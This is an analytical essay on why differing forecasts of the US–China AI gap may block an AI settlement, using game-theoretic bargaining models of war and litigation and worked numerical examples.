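# How disagreement over the future of the US–China AI gap obstructs a settlement

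## What would a settlement between the United States and China over AI be?

The United States and China are the two leading builders of artificial intelligence, and the best American systems are more capable than the best Chinese ones. Analysts measure this AI gap in months, benchmark points or computing capacity. During 2026 the two governments discussed AI at their leaders' summits and agreed on some modest steps, but they did not agree to limit the competition itself or set rules for it. One possible explanation is that Washington and Beijing expect the gap to develop differently, and each would rather wait than accept terms that fit the other's forecast. Testing this explanation requires knowing what a larger deal would contain and why two rivals might be expected to reach one.

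### Who would sign, and over what

Only the two governments can sign an agreement that binds both countries, but companies build the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the American frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability yet reached, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the strongest Chinese models. In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their call for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither government took up the idea. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump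 and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article.

A deal could limit access to chips as well as the pace of frontier development. Training and running large models takes computing capacity, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American firms such as Nvidia design the best of these. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit sales of advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China, but some sales are still allowed. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese orders for it had been few, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington could loosen these controls as its part of a bargain, or tighten them as a threat.

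The two countries could also restrict military uses of AI. Shortly before Bessent spoke, Trump and Xi had already agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. The two countries could also bargain over who writes the rules for other countries, since any third country would find it hard to ignore a standard that both of them enforced.

### A hotline and a halt

Some agreements do not address any of this. At the September summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. (The White House text uses the term "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.) Such a channel is a narrow safety measure. It may well stop an accident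 from turning into a crisis, but it leaves each country free to train any model it likes.

A settlement would limit the competition itself or set rules for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full proposal. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither country could train a new model of even that size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than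 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access. The coalition would also prohibit some research, since better algorithms can make up for a smaller training run. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the coalition.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they list giving up the American lead among its drawbacks. A government considering such terms has to forecast what position it would hold in five or ten years if it refused them. It can agree to the incident channel without making that forecast. Bessent made much the same distinction about the military pledge, which, according to Reuters, he described as having nothing to do with competition.

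A settlement could slow frontier AI development in both countries without stopping it. Several American proposals from the autumn of 2026 concern this approach, called "pacing". In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the think tank Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their talks. Even a deal short of a halt raises the question of relative position. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) assumes that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves China permanently in second place.

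### Why a missing deal needs explaining

Research on war gives a reason to treat rivals' failure to agree as a puzzle, even though such failures are common. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that wars are destructive and that both sides know this beforehand. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it at the start and avoid the fighting. Showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost therefore doesn't explain a war. An explanation has to show what kept them from finding a deal that both preferred to fighting. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this approach has replaced the older picture of states simply seeking victory in widely used textbooks.

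In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they fight instead, each loses $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither will settle for less than $30. Because these two minimums add up to only $60, the players can split the $100 so that each gets more than $30, which is better for both than fighting.

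More generally, suppose the whole prize is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would leave A worse off by *c* and B by *d*. War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B. These add up to 1 − (*c* + *d*), whatever *p* is. As long as *c* + *d* is positive, the sum is less than 1, so the prize is big enough to give both sides more than they expect from fighting. Both do better than war under any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*.

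In this model, a side's no-deal outcome is what it expects to get if there is no deal. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to their no-deal outcomes.

A change in relative strength (*p*) moves the bargaining range towards one side or the other but doesn't change its width, which is *c* + *d*, the combined cost of fighting. The exception is near the ends of the scale, where part of the range is cut off because neither side can get more than everything. A stronger side can therefore get better terms without making a deal impossible. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on the same model, points out that even a side certain to lose may hold out for something, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. China's being behind in AI therefore doesn't, by itself, explain the absence of a deal.

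The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if they do not know what it is. Neither side can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. And the prize must be divisible. France and Prussia quarrelled in 1870 over the Spanish throne, which could not in practice be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually pay each other off or bring other issues into the bargain. The United States and China have many other issues they could bring in, including trade.

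### Two ways for bargaining to fail

If a bargaining range exists, rational governments can still miss it, and Fearon finds two main reasons why.

One is private information, meaning facts that a side knows about its own strength and its opponent does not. Ignorance alone would not cause a war, since both sides would gain by sharing what they know and avoiding the fighting. But each side also wants good terms, so it has a motive to exaggerate or hide its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The estimates could not both be right, because the two chances of victory added up to well over one. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it had no way to convey this to Russia. The Russians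 had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed account of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

A settlement over AI would also need more than each government's word. Much of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore deals with finding out how many chips each country has and what those chips are running, through measures including power-consumption monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

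The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. Suppose A is weak now but will be strong next year, and both sides know it. A would like to promise moderation, but once it is strong it can demand a new division, and B will have to accept because fighting a strong A is worse. The most A can offer in compensation is everything today. If one year of everything followed by many years of very little is worth less to B than a war now, B attacks. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not necessarily because it fears being attacked. German leaders in 1914 saw Russia's growing army in roughly this way.

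Fearon describes a variant in which the thing under negotiation is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two sides fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Chips seem similar, because a government that hands over compute as part of a deal also strengthens the other side for the next round of talks.

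### From war to continued racing

Fearon built his model for war, but if the United States and China reach no settlement over AI, they go on racing rather than go to war. The companies train bigger models, Washington adjusts its export controls, and Chinese firms try to catch up or to do without American chips. How much of the model applies to this race?

The basic comparison in Fearon's model of war, between fighting and settling, also applies to the AI race. Each government expects some share of what AI will bring, in income, military advantage and influence over the rules, if the race continues. That expected share can replace the chance of victory, *p*, without changing the arithmetic. Racing also causes losses that a deal could spare both sides, such as duplicated spending and safety work that companies skip in their hurry. There is precedent for using this logic outside war, since Fearon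 remarks that it exactly parallels work on why some lawsuits go to trial when the parties could have settled.

An AI race has no final battle, unlike the simplest version of the war model, in which the two sides fight once and the winner takes everything. A government that turns down an AI deal this year can come back next year, when there will be new AI models on the market and new evidence about who is ahead. Refusing a deal is therefore partly a way of waiting, which is attractive to a government that expects to be stronger later.

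The losses from racing are also less certain. Fearon's result holds only if fighting is a net loss, and he sets aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. AI development produces useful things along the way, and officials often speak of it as a good in itself. Bessent, for example, called the lead of the American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues, who think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, would put the loss from racing far higher. Since the two sides' combined loss sets the width of the bargaining range, governments that expect to lose little by racing will see a narrow one.

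The simple model leaves out the downsides of the deal itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, burdening industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. In the $100 example, if making the agreement work used up $50, the players would have only $50 to share, and two people who each insist on $30 could not both be satisfied. A settlement is possible only if the two countries expect racing to do them more harm than the settlement would.

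The largest difference between a war and an AI race is in what *p* means. In a war, it is the odds of winning a fight that could start tomorrow. In an AI race, it is a forecast, over many years, of a technology that keeps surprising the people who build it. Neither of Fearon's two mechanisms fully covers disagreement over such a forecast. Private information concerns facts that one side hides, and the standard commitment problem arises when both sides agree about who will be stronger. Washington and Beijing might look at the same published models and chip sales and each conclude that its relative position will improve. This leaves open what happens to the bargaining range when the two sides' forecasts differ.

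## How can opposite forecasts leave no deal that both sides accept?

In Fearon's basic model, both sides' chances of winning come from one number, *p*, so they always add up to 1. Two governments' forecasts of an AI race need not add up to 1. Washington can expect to get most of the prize while Beijing expects to get half.

Let the prize again be worth 1. If racing continues, the United States expects a share *u* for itself and China expects a share *v* for itself, each by its own forecast. Racing costs the United States *c* and China *d*. The American no-deal outcome is then *u* − *c*, and Washington will refuse any deal that gives it less. China will refuse anything below *v* − *d*, so it will leave the United States at most 1 − *v* + *d*. If the American minimum is higher than the Chinese maximum, no deal can satisfy both. That happens when

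*u* + *v* − 1 > *c* + *d*

The left side is the amount by which the two governments' expected shares together exceed the whole prize. When it is positive, the governments are mutually optimistic about future power. The right side is the combined cost of racing, which was the full width of the bargaining range in Fearon's model. Each point of mutual optimism narrows that range by one point, until none of it remains.

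### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States thinks the AI gap will widen and expects to win 0.8 of the prize by racing, while China thinks the gap will close and expects to win 0.5. Each would also lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by racing. The United States would therefore accept no less than 0.7 in a deal. China would accept no less than 0.4, which leaves at most 0.6 for the United States. No division satisfies both because their expected shares add up to 0.3 more than the whole prize, and their combined losses from racing offset only 0.2 of that.

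Both governments would have reason to regret racing, whoever turned out to be right. If the American forecast is correct, the race leaves the United States with 0.7 and China with 0.1 after costs, and both would have done better to split the prize 0.8 to 0.2 at the start. If the Chinese forecast is correct, each ends up with 0.4, and an even split would have been better for both. But the governments have to choose a deal before they know which forecast is correct, and no single deal gives both of them more than they expect from racing, because the United States expects 0.7 and China expects 0.4, which add up to more than the whole prize.

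Now suppose the two governments swap forecasts. The United States expects the gap to close and leave it with 0.5, while China expects the gap to widen and leave it with 0.2. The United States will accept 0.4 or more and China will let it have up to 0.9, so both would accept any American share in that range. The range is 0.5 wide, compared with 0.2 if they had agreed, even though they disagree by as much as before. Disagreement obstructs a deal only when each government's forecast favours its own side.

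### The same condition in lawsuits

Economists worked out this condition for lawsuits decades ago. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, reviews the argument. A plaintiff and a defendant try to settle before trial. If the judge finds the defendant guilty, the defendant must pay *J*. The plaintiff puts the chance of that at *p*1 and the defendant puts it at *p*2, and a trial would cost them *c*1 and *c*2. The plaintiff won't take less than *p*1 × *J* − *c*1, and the defendant won't pay more than *p*2 × *J* + *c*2. They cannot settle when

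*p*1 − *p*2 > (*c*1 + *c*2) / *J*

This condition looks different from the one for the AI race because both probabilities refer to the same event, a guilty verdict. The plaintiff puts its own chance of winning at *p*1, and the defendant puts its own at 1 − *p*2. Together these exceed 1 by *p*1 − *p*2, the same excess as before. Dividing the costs by *J* expresses them as a fraction of the prize.

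Settlement is also easier when a judge can award part of the disputed sum than when the winner takes everything, because people who disagree sharply about who will win disagree less about the average award. Yildiz describes work by Andreoni and Madoff that makes this comparison.

The same should hold for AI. If 0.8 and 0.5 in the example are each side's estimate of its own chance of coming first, and the winner gets everything, there is no deal. If the winner instead gets 0.7 of the prize and the loser gets 0.3, the United States expects 0.62 and China expects 0.5. After costs, the United States wants at least 0.52 and China will let it have up to 0.6, so a deal is possible. The forecast matters more to a government that thinks the first country to reach some level of AI will permanently dominate the other than to one that thinks second place is tolerable.

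Unlike an AI race, though, a lawsuit ends with a verdict. Yildiz warns that the simple model can mislead when people are optimistic about their future bargaining power in general, because they can keep bargaining as events unfold.

In most bargaining models, a different kind of deal can get around this problem. Powell (2006), building on Fearon's work, points out that two sides can reach agreement even over a prize that can't be divided. If side A would win a war with probability *p*, they can hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability *p* and avoid the war. But Powell notes that this argument depends on both sides assigning the same probabilities. In the worked example, the United States would refuse any lottery that gave it less than a 70% chance, and China would refuse any that gave the United States more than 60%, so no lottery would be acceptable to both.

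### What a shared fear of catastrophe does

So far, racing has imposed a loss on each side but left the prize intact. Now suppose both governments believe there is a 10% chance that racing destroys the whole prize, for example because humans lose control of a very capable AI system, and that a deal would remove this danger. The race is now worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62 to the United States and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 to China, so China will concede up to 0.65. A deal is possible again, but only if the American share is between 0.62 and 0.65.

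Neither government has changed its forecast of the gap. Each still expects the same share of whatever survives, but the risk of destruction makes that share worth less. If *r* is the chance of destruction, the two minimums add up to 1.3 × (1 − *r*) − 0.2, which falls to 1 when *r* is about 7.7%. Below that level of risk, the two minimums add up to more than 1, so mutual optimism still rules out a deal.

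The risk of catastrophe lowers the American minimum by 0.08 but the Chinese minimum by only 0.05, because the United States expects to own more of what a catastrophe would destroy. If only the United States believed in the risk, no deal would be possible, since it would accept no less than 0.62 and China would still offer no more than 0.6. For one side's belief to make a deal possible, the United States would have to put the risk at 12.5% or China would have to put it at 20%.

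A real settlement would probably not bring the risk down to zero. If racing carried a 10% risk and the settlement still left 5%, the two sides would have an expected 0.95 to divide, but their minimums of 0.62 and 0.35 add up to 0.97, so there would again be no deal that both would accept. With 5% still left under the settlement, racing would have to carry a risk of about 11.5% for a deal to be possible. The incentive to settle depends on how much danger the settlement removes, so a government that doubts the inspections has less reason to make concessions for the sake of safety.

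However, the example assumes that each side would lose only its share of the prize in a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a loss greater than the whole benefit of winning safely, since a catastrophe might include the collapse of civilisation. In its game-theoretic model of two states, a pause is in each state's own interest if the perceived loss is high enough. Similarly, in the worked example, a risk of about 3% would be enough for a deal if each government also counted a catastrophe as an extra loss equal to the full prize.

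*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country, and the effect there is even larger. To calculate a country's payoff from racing, the model adds what the country gains from surviving to what it gains from its share of control, multiplies the sum by the chance that no catastrophe happens, and subtracts development costs. In Gan's illustrative figures, the chance of catastrophe is 40% in a race and 10% in a mutual pause. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower costs.

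Gan's model contains no mutual optimism, because the two countries' shares of control always add up to 1. We can add some by making both countries certain that a race would give them full control. In the example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, so each country would then value racing at 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. A pause that preserved an even division of control would still be worth 2.5. Even the most extreme mutual optimism would therefore leave a gain from pausing, though it would shrink from 1.5 to 0.3. But the gain also has to cover the cost of monitoring, which in Gan's baseline is about 0.86 for each country at the start of the pause, so the agreement would fail because verification costs too much. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the result shouldn't be taken as a prediction.

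*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate limits would probably all believe the dangers are serious, and notes that leading AI figures from both countries signed a 2023 statement about them. It adds that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or more. If both governments believed the risk was one in three, both would accept any American share from about 0.43 to 0.77 in the example, and the dispute over the gap would hardly matter.

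Uncertainty can also make a deal easier. Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty over whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) can be built at all makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Governments with no idea who will come out ahead can agree to split the gains evenly, which they cannot do when they hold opposite forecasts and each is confident of coming out ahead.

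### Disagreement about the present and about the future

The idea that conflict comes from differing estimates of strength is older than these models. The historian Geoffrey Blainey studied international wars since 1700 for *The Causes of War* (1973). His central claim, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars?* (2022), is that war starts when "two nations disagree on their relative strength". He also argued that peace comes once the combatants roughly agree on which of them is stronger (Kirkus Reviews, 1973). Contrary to common belief, he thought that clear superiority on one side keeps the peace better than an even balance of power, presumably because the two sides then have less reason to disagree about their relative strength.

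Blainey's thesis is mainly about disagreement over current strength, but the worked example leaves no deal even when both governments agree about that. Suppose both accept that a division based on today's AI systems would give the United States 0.65 and China 0.35. The United States expects its share to rise to 0.8, and China expects its own to rise to 0.5. If a mediator proposed today's division, the United States would refuse because it wants 0.7, and China would refuse because it wants 0.4.

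In practice, present and future strength are hard to separate. A Hoover Institution review of Blainey's book lists the seven factors that make up relative strength in his account, and some concern the future, such as predictions of how outside nations would behave. Even an obvious difference in present strength can leave both sides confident. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models a conflict in which the stronger country hopes that its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker one hopes to survive that battle and then outlast an enemy that has less will to go on. Debs uses the model to explain the Pacific War between the United States and Japan. By the same reasoning, China could admit that American models are better today and still expect to do well in the end.

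Disagreement about present strength needs a different remedy from disagreement about future strength. Governments can settle much of the disagreement about present strength by measurement. They can run the same tests on each other's released models or count the chips in known data centres, although unreleased models are harder to assess. But no test available today can show which country will be ahead in five years. Clear superiority, which Blainey thought was good for peace, won't reassure anyone if the weaker side thinks it is temporary.

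Two well-informed governments may not be able to sustain such a disagreement. Fearon accepts that optimism on both sides can "obscure the bargaining range", but adds that rational states should know there is only one true probability, and therefore that some acceptable deal must exist.

### Who wants to settle now

A government has a reason to settle early if it expects to grow weaker, and to wait if it expects to grow stronger. Dong (2023) includes this incentive in a model of delay, where a rising state may stall on purpose. The state can pass this off as an ordinary delay as long as its opponent thinks it is probably not rising.

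Each government can expect the gap to widen or to close, which gives four combinations.

| Washington expects the gap to | Beijing expects the gap to | Who wants to settle now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen | Close | Neither | Mutual optimism: there may be no deal that fits both forecasts |
| Close | Widen | Both | None from the forecasts, since both sides are pessimistic |
| Widen | Widen | China | Commitment problem: the United States will be stronger later |
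| Close | Close | United States | Commitment problem: China will be stronger later |

Only one of these combinations is mutual optimism, provided that governments that agree on the direction of change also roughly agree on its size. They might not, and then a deal could fail even if both expected the gap to widen. If Washington expected 0.95 of the prize and Beijing expected to keep 0.3, the shares would add up to 1.25. That exceeds the whole prize by 0.25, so costs of 0.2 would be too small to make room for a deal.

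When the forecasts match, a bargaining range exists. Suppose both governments expect the United States to end up with a share of 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 by racing. Any American share between 0.7 and 0.9 is then better for both than racing. The difficulty is making the deal last, since the side that grows stronger may want to reopen it.

Powell works out when this difficulty is bad enough to cause a war. As in Fearon's account, the rising side cannot commit to future concessions, even though it can give up everything today. Bargaining therefore fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by force.

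In the simplest case, war destroys a fraction *k* of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning jumps from *p* to *p* + Δ after one period. By fighting now, the declining side gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) per period. If it waits, it can have everything for one period, but after that it gets only 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *k*). When both sides care enough about the distant future, the single good period counts for very little, and fighting now is better if

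Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be more than 0.25. The shift must therefore be large and fast relative to how much war would destroy. A rise of 0.3 in a single period would be enough for war, but the same rise spread evenly over three periods may not be, because the two sides can adjust their bargain a little each time. Debs adds that a shift of a given size is more likely to cause a breakdown when the rising side starts out weaker, because its opponent then gains more by fighting at once. That would apply mostly when both governments expect China to catch up.

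Powell's model doesn't fit AI perfectly. In the model, the declining side can lock in its current strength by attacking. A government that simply keeps racing doesn't lock in its strength, and if it expects to fall behind, refusing a deal only makes its position worse. It would need a more forceful option. The United States could tighten its export controls, for instance, but China's options are more worrying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the risk that adversaries start a preventive conflict because they expect powerful AI to give the United States a decisive advantage. It finds that the United States would struggle to promise credibly not to abuse such an advantage if adversaries were very confident of both the advantage and the abuse, but would find it easier if they had serious doubts.

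Doubt about how power will shift may make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, whereas standard models assume that states know them. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict. The paper reports support for this result in data on past power shifts and wars between states.

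A rising side can also give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to do this. For AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could provide proof of how they have been used or block forbidden uses. Governments could use these chips to enforce caps on training, or to share access to leading models without giving the models away. The report concedes that this is a lot to ask of a leading country, which would be giving up a very significant technological advantage.

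A cap on AI development may also fail to keep the two countries' relative strength constant. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly broke a mutual pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited two years to break the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding compute, so a secret programme that started later could progress faster.

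These arrangements help most when the two governments agree about which of them will need protection. Under mutual optimism, they disagree about this. If China expects to catch up and the United States expects to pull further ahead, neither has much reason to make concessions in return for the other's promise of restraint.

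## Can well-informed governments go on disagreeing about the future?

In the worked example, the United States expects 0.8 of the prize and China expects 0.5, and each keeps its forecast even though it knows the other's. A careful government might reconsider its forecast if an equally capable rival is willing to stake a great deal on the opposite one, because the rival may have information that the government lacks.

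Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove in *Mutual Optimism and War* that, under certain conditions, mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war. If the theorem also holds for an AI race, mutual optimism cannot explain why Washington and Beijing have no settlement.

### Why a rival's confidence is a warning

Fey and Ramsay start with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. Each then says whether they want to bet on having the higher number. If both say yes, the loser pays the winner, and each also pays a small fee. If either says no, neither pays anything.

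Alice at first thinks she should bet if she has a 4, 5 or 6, because she would be more likely to win than to lose. Bob thinks the same about his own die. But if Bob bets only with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse to bet with that number. Bob can work this out too, so both would bet only with a 5 or 6, and now a 5 can at best tie. If they bet only with a 6, every bet ends in a tie and both players lose the fee. So neither ever bets, however good their roll.

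In the version about war, each state has private facts, such as the quality of its troops, instead of a die. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The states have a common prior, which means that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Any difference between their estimates must therefore come from private information.
- War is wasteful, and both states know it.
- War happens only if both states stand firm. A state that would rather settle can always get a settlement, and the terms do not depend on which state asked for it.
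- War is a public event. When it is about to happen, both states know it, and each knows that the other knows.

The proof considers every situation in which the two states would fight. In each, state A must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from the settlement, or it would have settled. A's average payoff from war over all these situations must therefore be at least its average share of the settlement, and the same is true of B. Because the states have a common prior, they agree on how likely each situation is, so their average chances of winning add up to 1. Their average shares of the settlement also add up to 1. For the two states combined, 1 minus the costs of war would then have to be at least 1, which is impossible.

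By this reasoning, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5 could coexist only until one government learned from the other's refusal to settle. Fey and Ramsay also show that the result holds even if leaders reason imperfectly, by ignoring bad news or failing to notice what an absence of news implies. It can break down if a leader rules out the true situation. Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians look for other causes of war, such as Germany's commitment problem in 1914.

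### Can one side impose peace?

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011) rejects the assumption that a state can always get a settlement. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each side, and the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first side can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to take its 0.2. Peace holds even though both sides know everything and one of them prefers war. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the theorem depends on this power to impose peace, not on optimism. A real state can avoid a war only by offering terms that its opponent likes at least as much as fighting.

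In a more common model of bargaining, one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the state making the offer doesn't know whether its opponent has a 75% or a 25% chance of winning a war. A strong opponent would accept 0.65 or more, and a weak one 0.15 or more. Offering 0.65 guarantees peace and leaves the first state with 0.35. If it offers only 0.15, it keeps 0.85 when the opponent is weak, but fights a war with an expected payoff of 0.15 when the opponent is strong. The low offer has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a strong opponent is below about 71%.

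War therefore happens when the first state is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the opponent is strong enough to refuse it. Otherwise, they settle. Optimism leads to war here because it makes a state ask for more and accept a higher risk of refusal.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model. Once the opponent refuses, revealing that it is strong, the first state would like to make a better offer, but the rules of the game do not allow one. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two states had a hotline, one would always call with an offer the other would accept.

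Slantchev and Tarar answer, first, that an opponent's refusal may not remove all of a state's optimism. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%. The first state's best opening offer is again 0.15. After a refusal, it would still do better to offer 0.4, which only an opponent with a 50% chance would accept, than 0.65. Second, if a call could always prevent war, a state that was happy with the status quo would never have to concede anything, because it could keep talking forever and its opponent's threat to fight would be empty.

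Betting also differs from bargaining in what people want to reveal. Someone with a good roll wants to hide it so that the other player will bet, and someone with a bad roll has no reason to bet. A willingness to bet is therefore good evidence of a good roll. In a dispute between states, even the weak side has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so its confidence is poor evidence that it is strong, and its opponent has less reason to revise its estimate.

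Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that a state with high resolve may fight even if it will probably lose, so its opponent cannot tell whether it has good information or cares a great deal about the outcome. Russian officials in July 1914 arguably lacked confidence in victory but still preferred war. Similarly, if Beijing refused an AI deal that kept China in second place, Washington couldn't tell whether China expected to catch up or found second place intolerable.

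Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can get a settlement just by asking for one. This assumption also fits an AI race badly, because if one government wants to stop racing, the other can keep going.

### When either side can start the fight

Fey and Ramsay later dropped this assumption in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), which lets either state start a war alone. One example concerns an unproven military technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each state is equally likely to have an offensive capability, only a defence, or neither, and knows only its own type. An offensive state beats an unprotected one 90% of the time but loses to a defended one 70% of the time. All other pairings have even odds. Peace gives each state half the prize.

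In the game's only equilibrium, offensive states attack and defended states do not, although a state of either type, knowing only its own type, expects to win about 57% of the time. Those odds would seem to make both types prefer war to an even split if the losses from war are small enough. But a defended state's choice matters only if its opponent isn't already attacking. Such an opponent has no offensive capability, so the defence gives no advantage and the odds are even.

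In this example, two defended states are mutually optimistic and stay at peace, while an offensive state attacks an unprotected one that is pessimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for war. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if war happens in such games, it also happens in some situations without mutual optimism. The possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

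In a second example, war breaks out with a probability of 8/9 even though no type of either state is optimistic. Every state attacks unless it has a certain weakness. A state that is not under attack can therefore infer that its opponent is weak, which makes attacking worthwhile. (The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.)

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, compare this to an office shared by two students. Either student can turn on the light, so if it is on when both are in, that does not mean both were needed to turn it on. Fey and Ramsay also object that only one side has private information in Slantchev and Tarar's model, whereas mutual optimism requires both sides to have some.

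These results apply only partly to AI. In the 2019 examples the peace terms are fixed, so one optimistic state is enough to upset them. If the terms are negotiable, the other state can offer the optimistic one a larger share. For that case, the 2011 paper defines mutual optimism as the no-deal condition from the worked example. Fey and Ramsay (2016) tried several definitions in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* and found that, even when terms are negotiable, mutual optimism is "at best a partial explanation for war".

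The two camps disagree partly about what the term "mutual optimism" should mean, since both accept that private information can make bargaining fail. But in Slantchev and Tarar's model, better information would prevent that failure. If governments still disagree after full disclosure, their disagreement must have another cause.

### Different starting beliefs

The common prior is the most important assumption here. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge in their 2007 paper that war may be possible without it. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam had already built a model without a common prior in 2004. As Smith and Stam (2006) describe it, two nations start with different beliefs about which would win a war fought to the end, and this difference is one of the basic potential causes of war.

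Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, doubt that differing priors explain war. They count education, culture and experience as information, and ask what else could make priors differ. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is much like saying that nations fight because they like to.

They also show that countries with a common prior can disagree more than critics of that assumption suppose. In their example, countries A and B watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war, and each interprets what it sees using its own military history. A puts its chance of beating B at 1/2, while B puts A's chance at 1/3. Both then learn the same new fact, which rules out one of the possible situations. A's estimate rises to 1 and B's only to 1/2, so the same news widens their disagreement. If Washington and Beijing interpret the same published model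 in opposite ways, that doesn't prove they have different priors.

Two rational governments with a common prior must agree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. They could go on disagreeing for a while if they doubted each other's sincerity. But if they believe each other and still disagree, either their priors differ or at least one of them is not fully rational.

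Forecasters can reasonably start with different priors about the AI gap. People agree that a die lands on 6 one time in six because they have rolled dice many times, but there is no record of earlier races to build advanced AI from which to count how often the leader stayed ahead. Forecasters therefore have to choose a comparison. Those who think of industries in which followers copied the leader's methods will expect the gap to close, while those who think of industries in which an early lead kept growing will expect it to widen.

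Now suppose Alice and Bob bet on an odd-looking coin that nobody has ever tossed. Alice thinks it has a 70% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks it has a 70% chance of landing tails. Neither has seen anything that the other hasn't. When Bob offers to bet on tails, Alice learns only that he holds a theory she has already considered and rejected. She has no reason to revise her estimate, so the reasoning that stopped the dice game never starts. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.4, and they can both know this and still want to bet.

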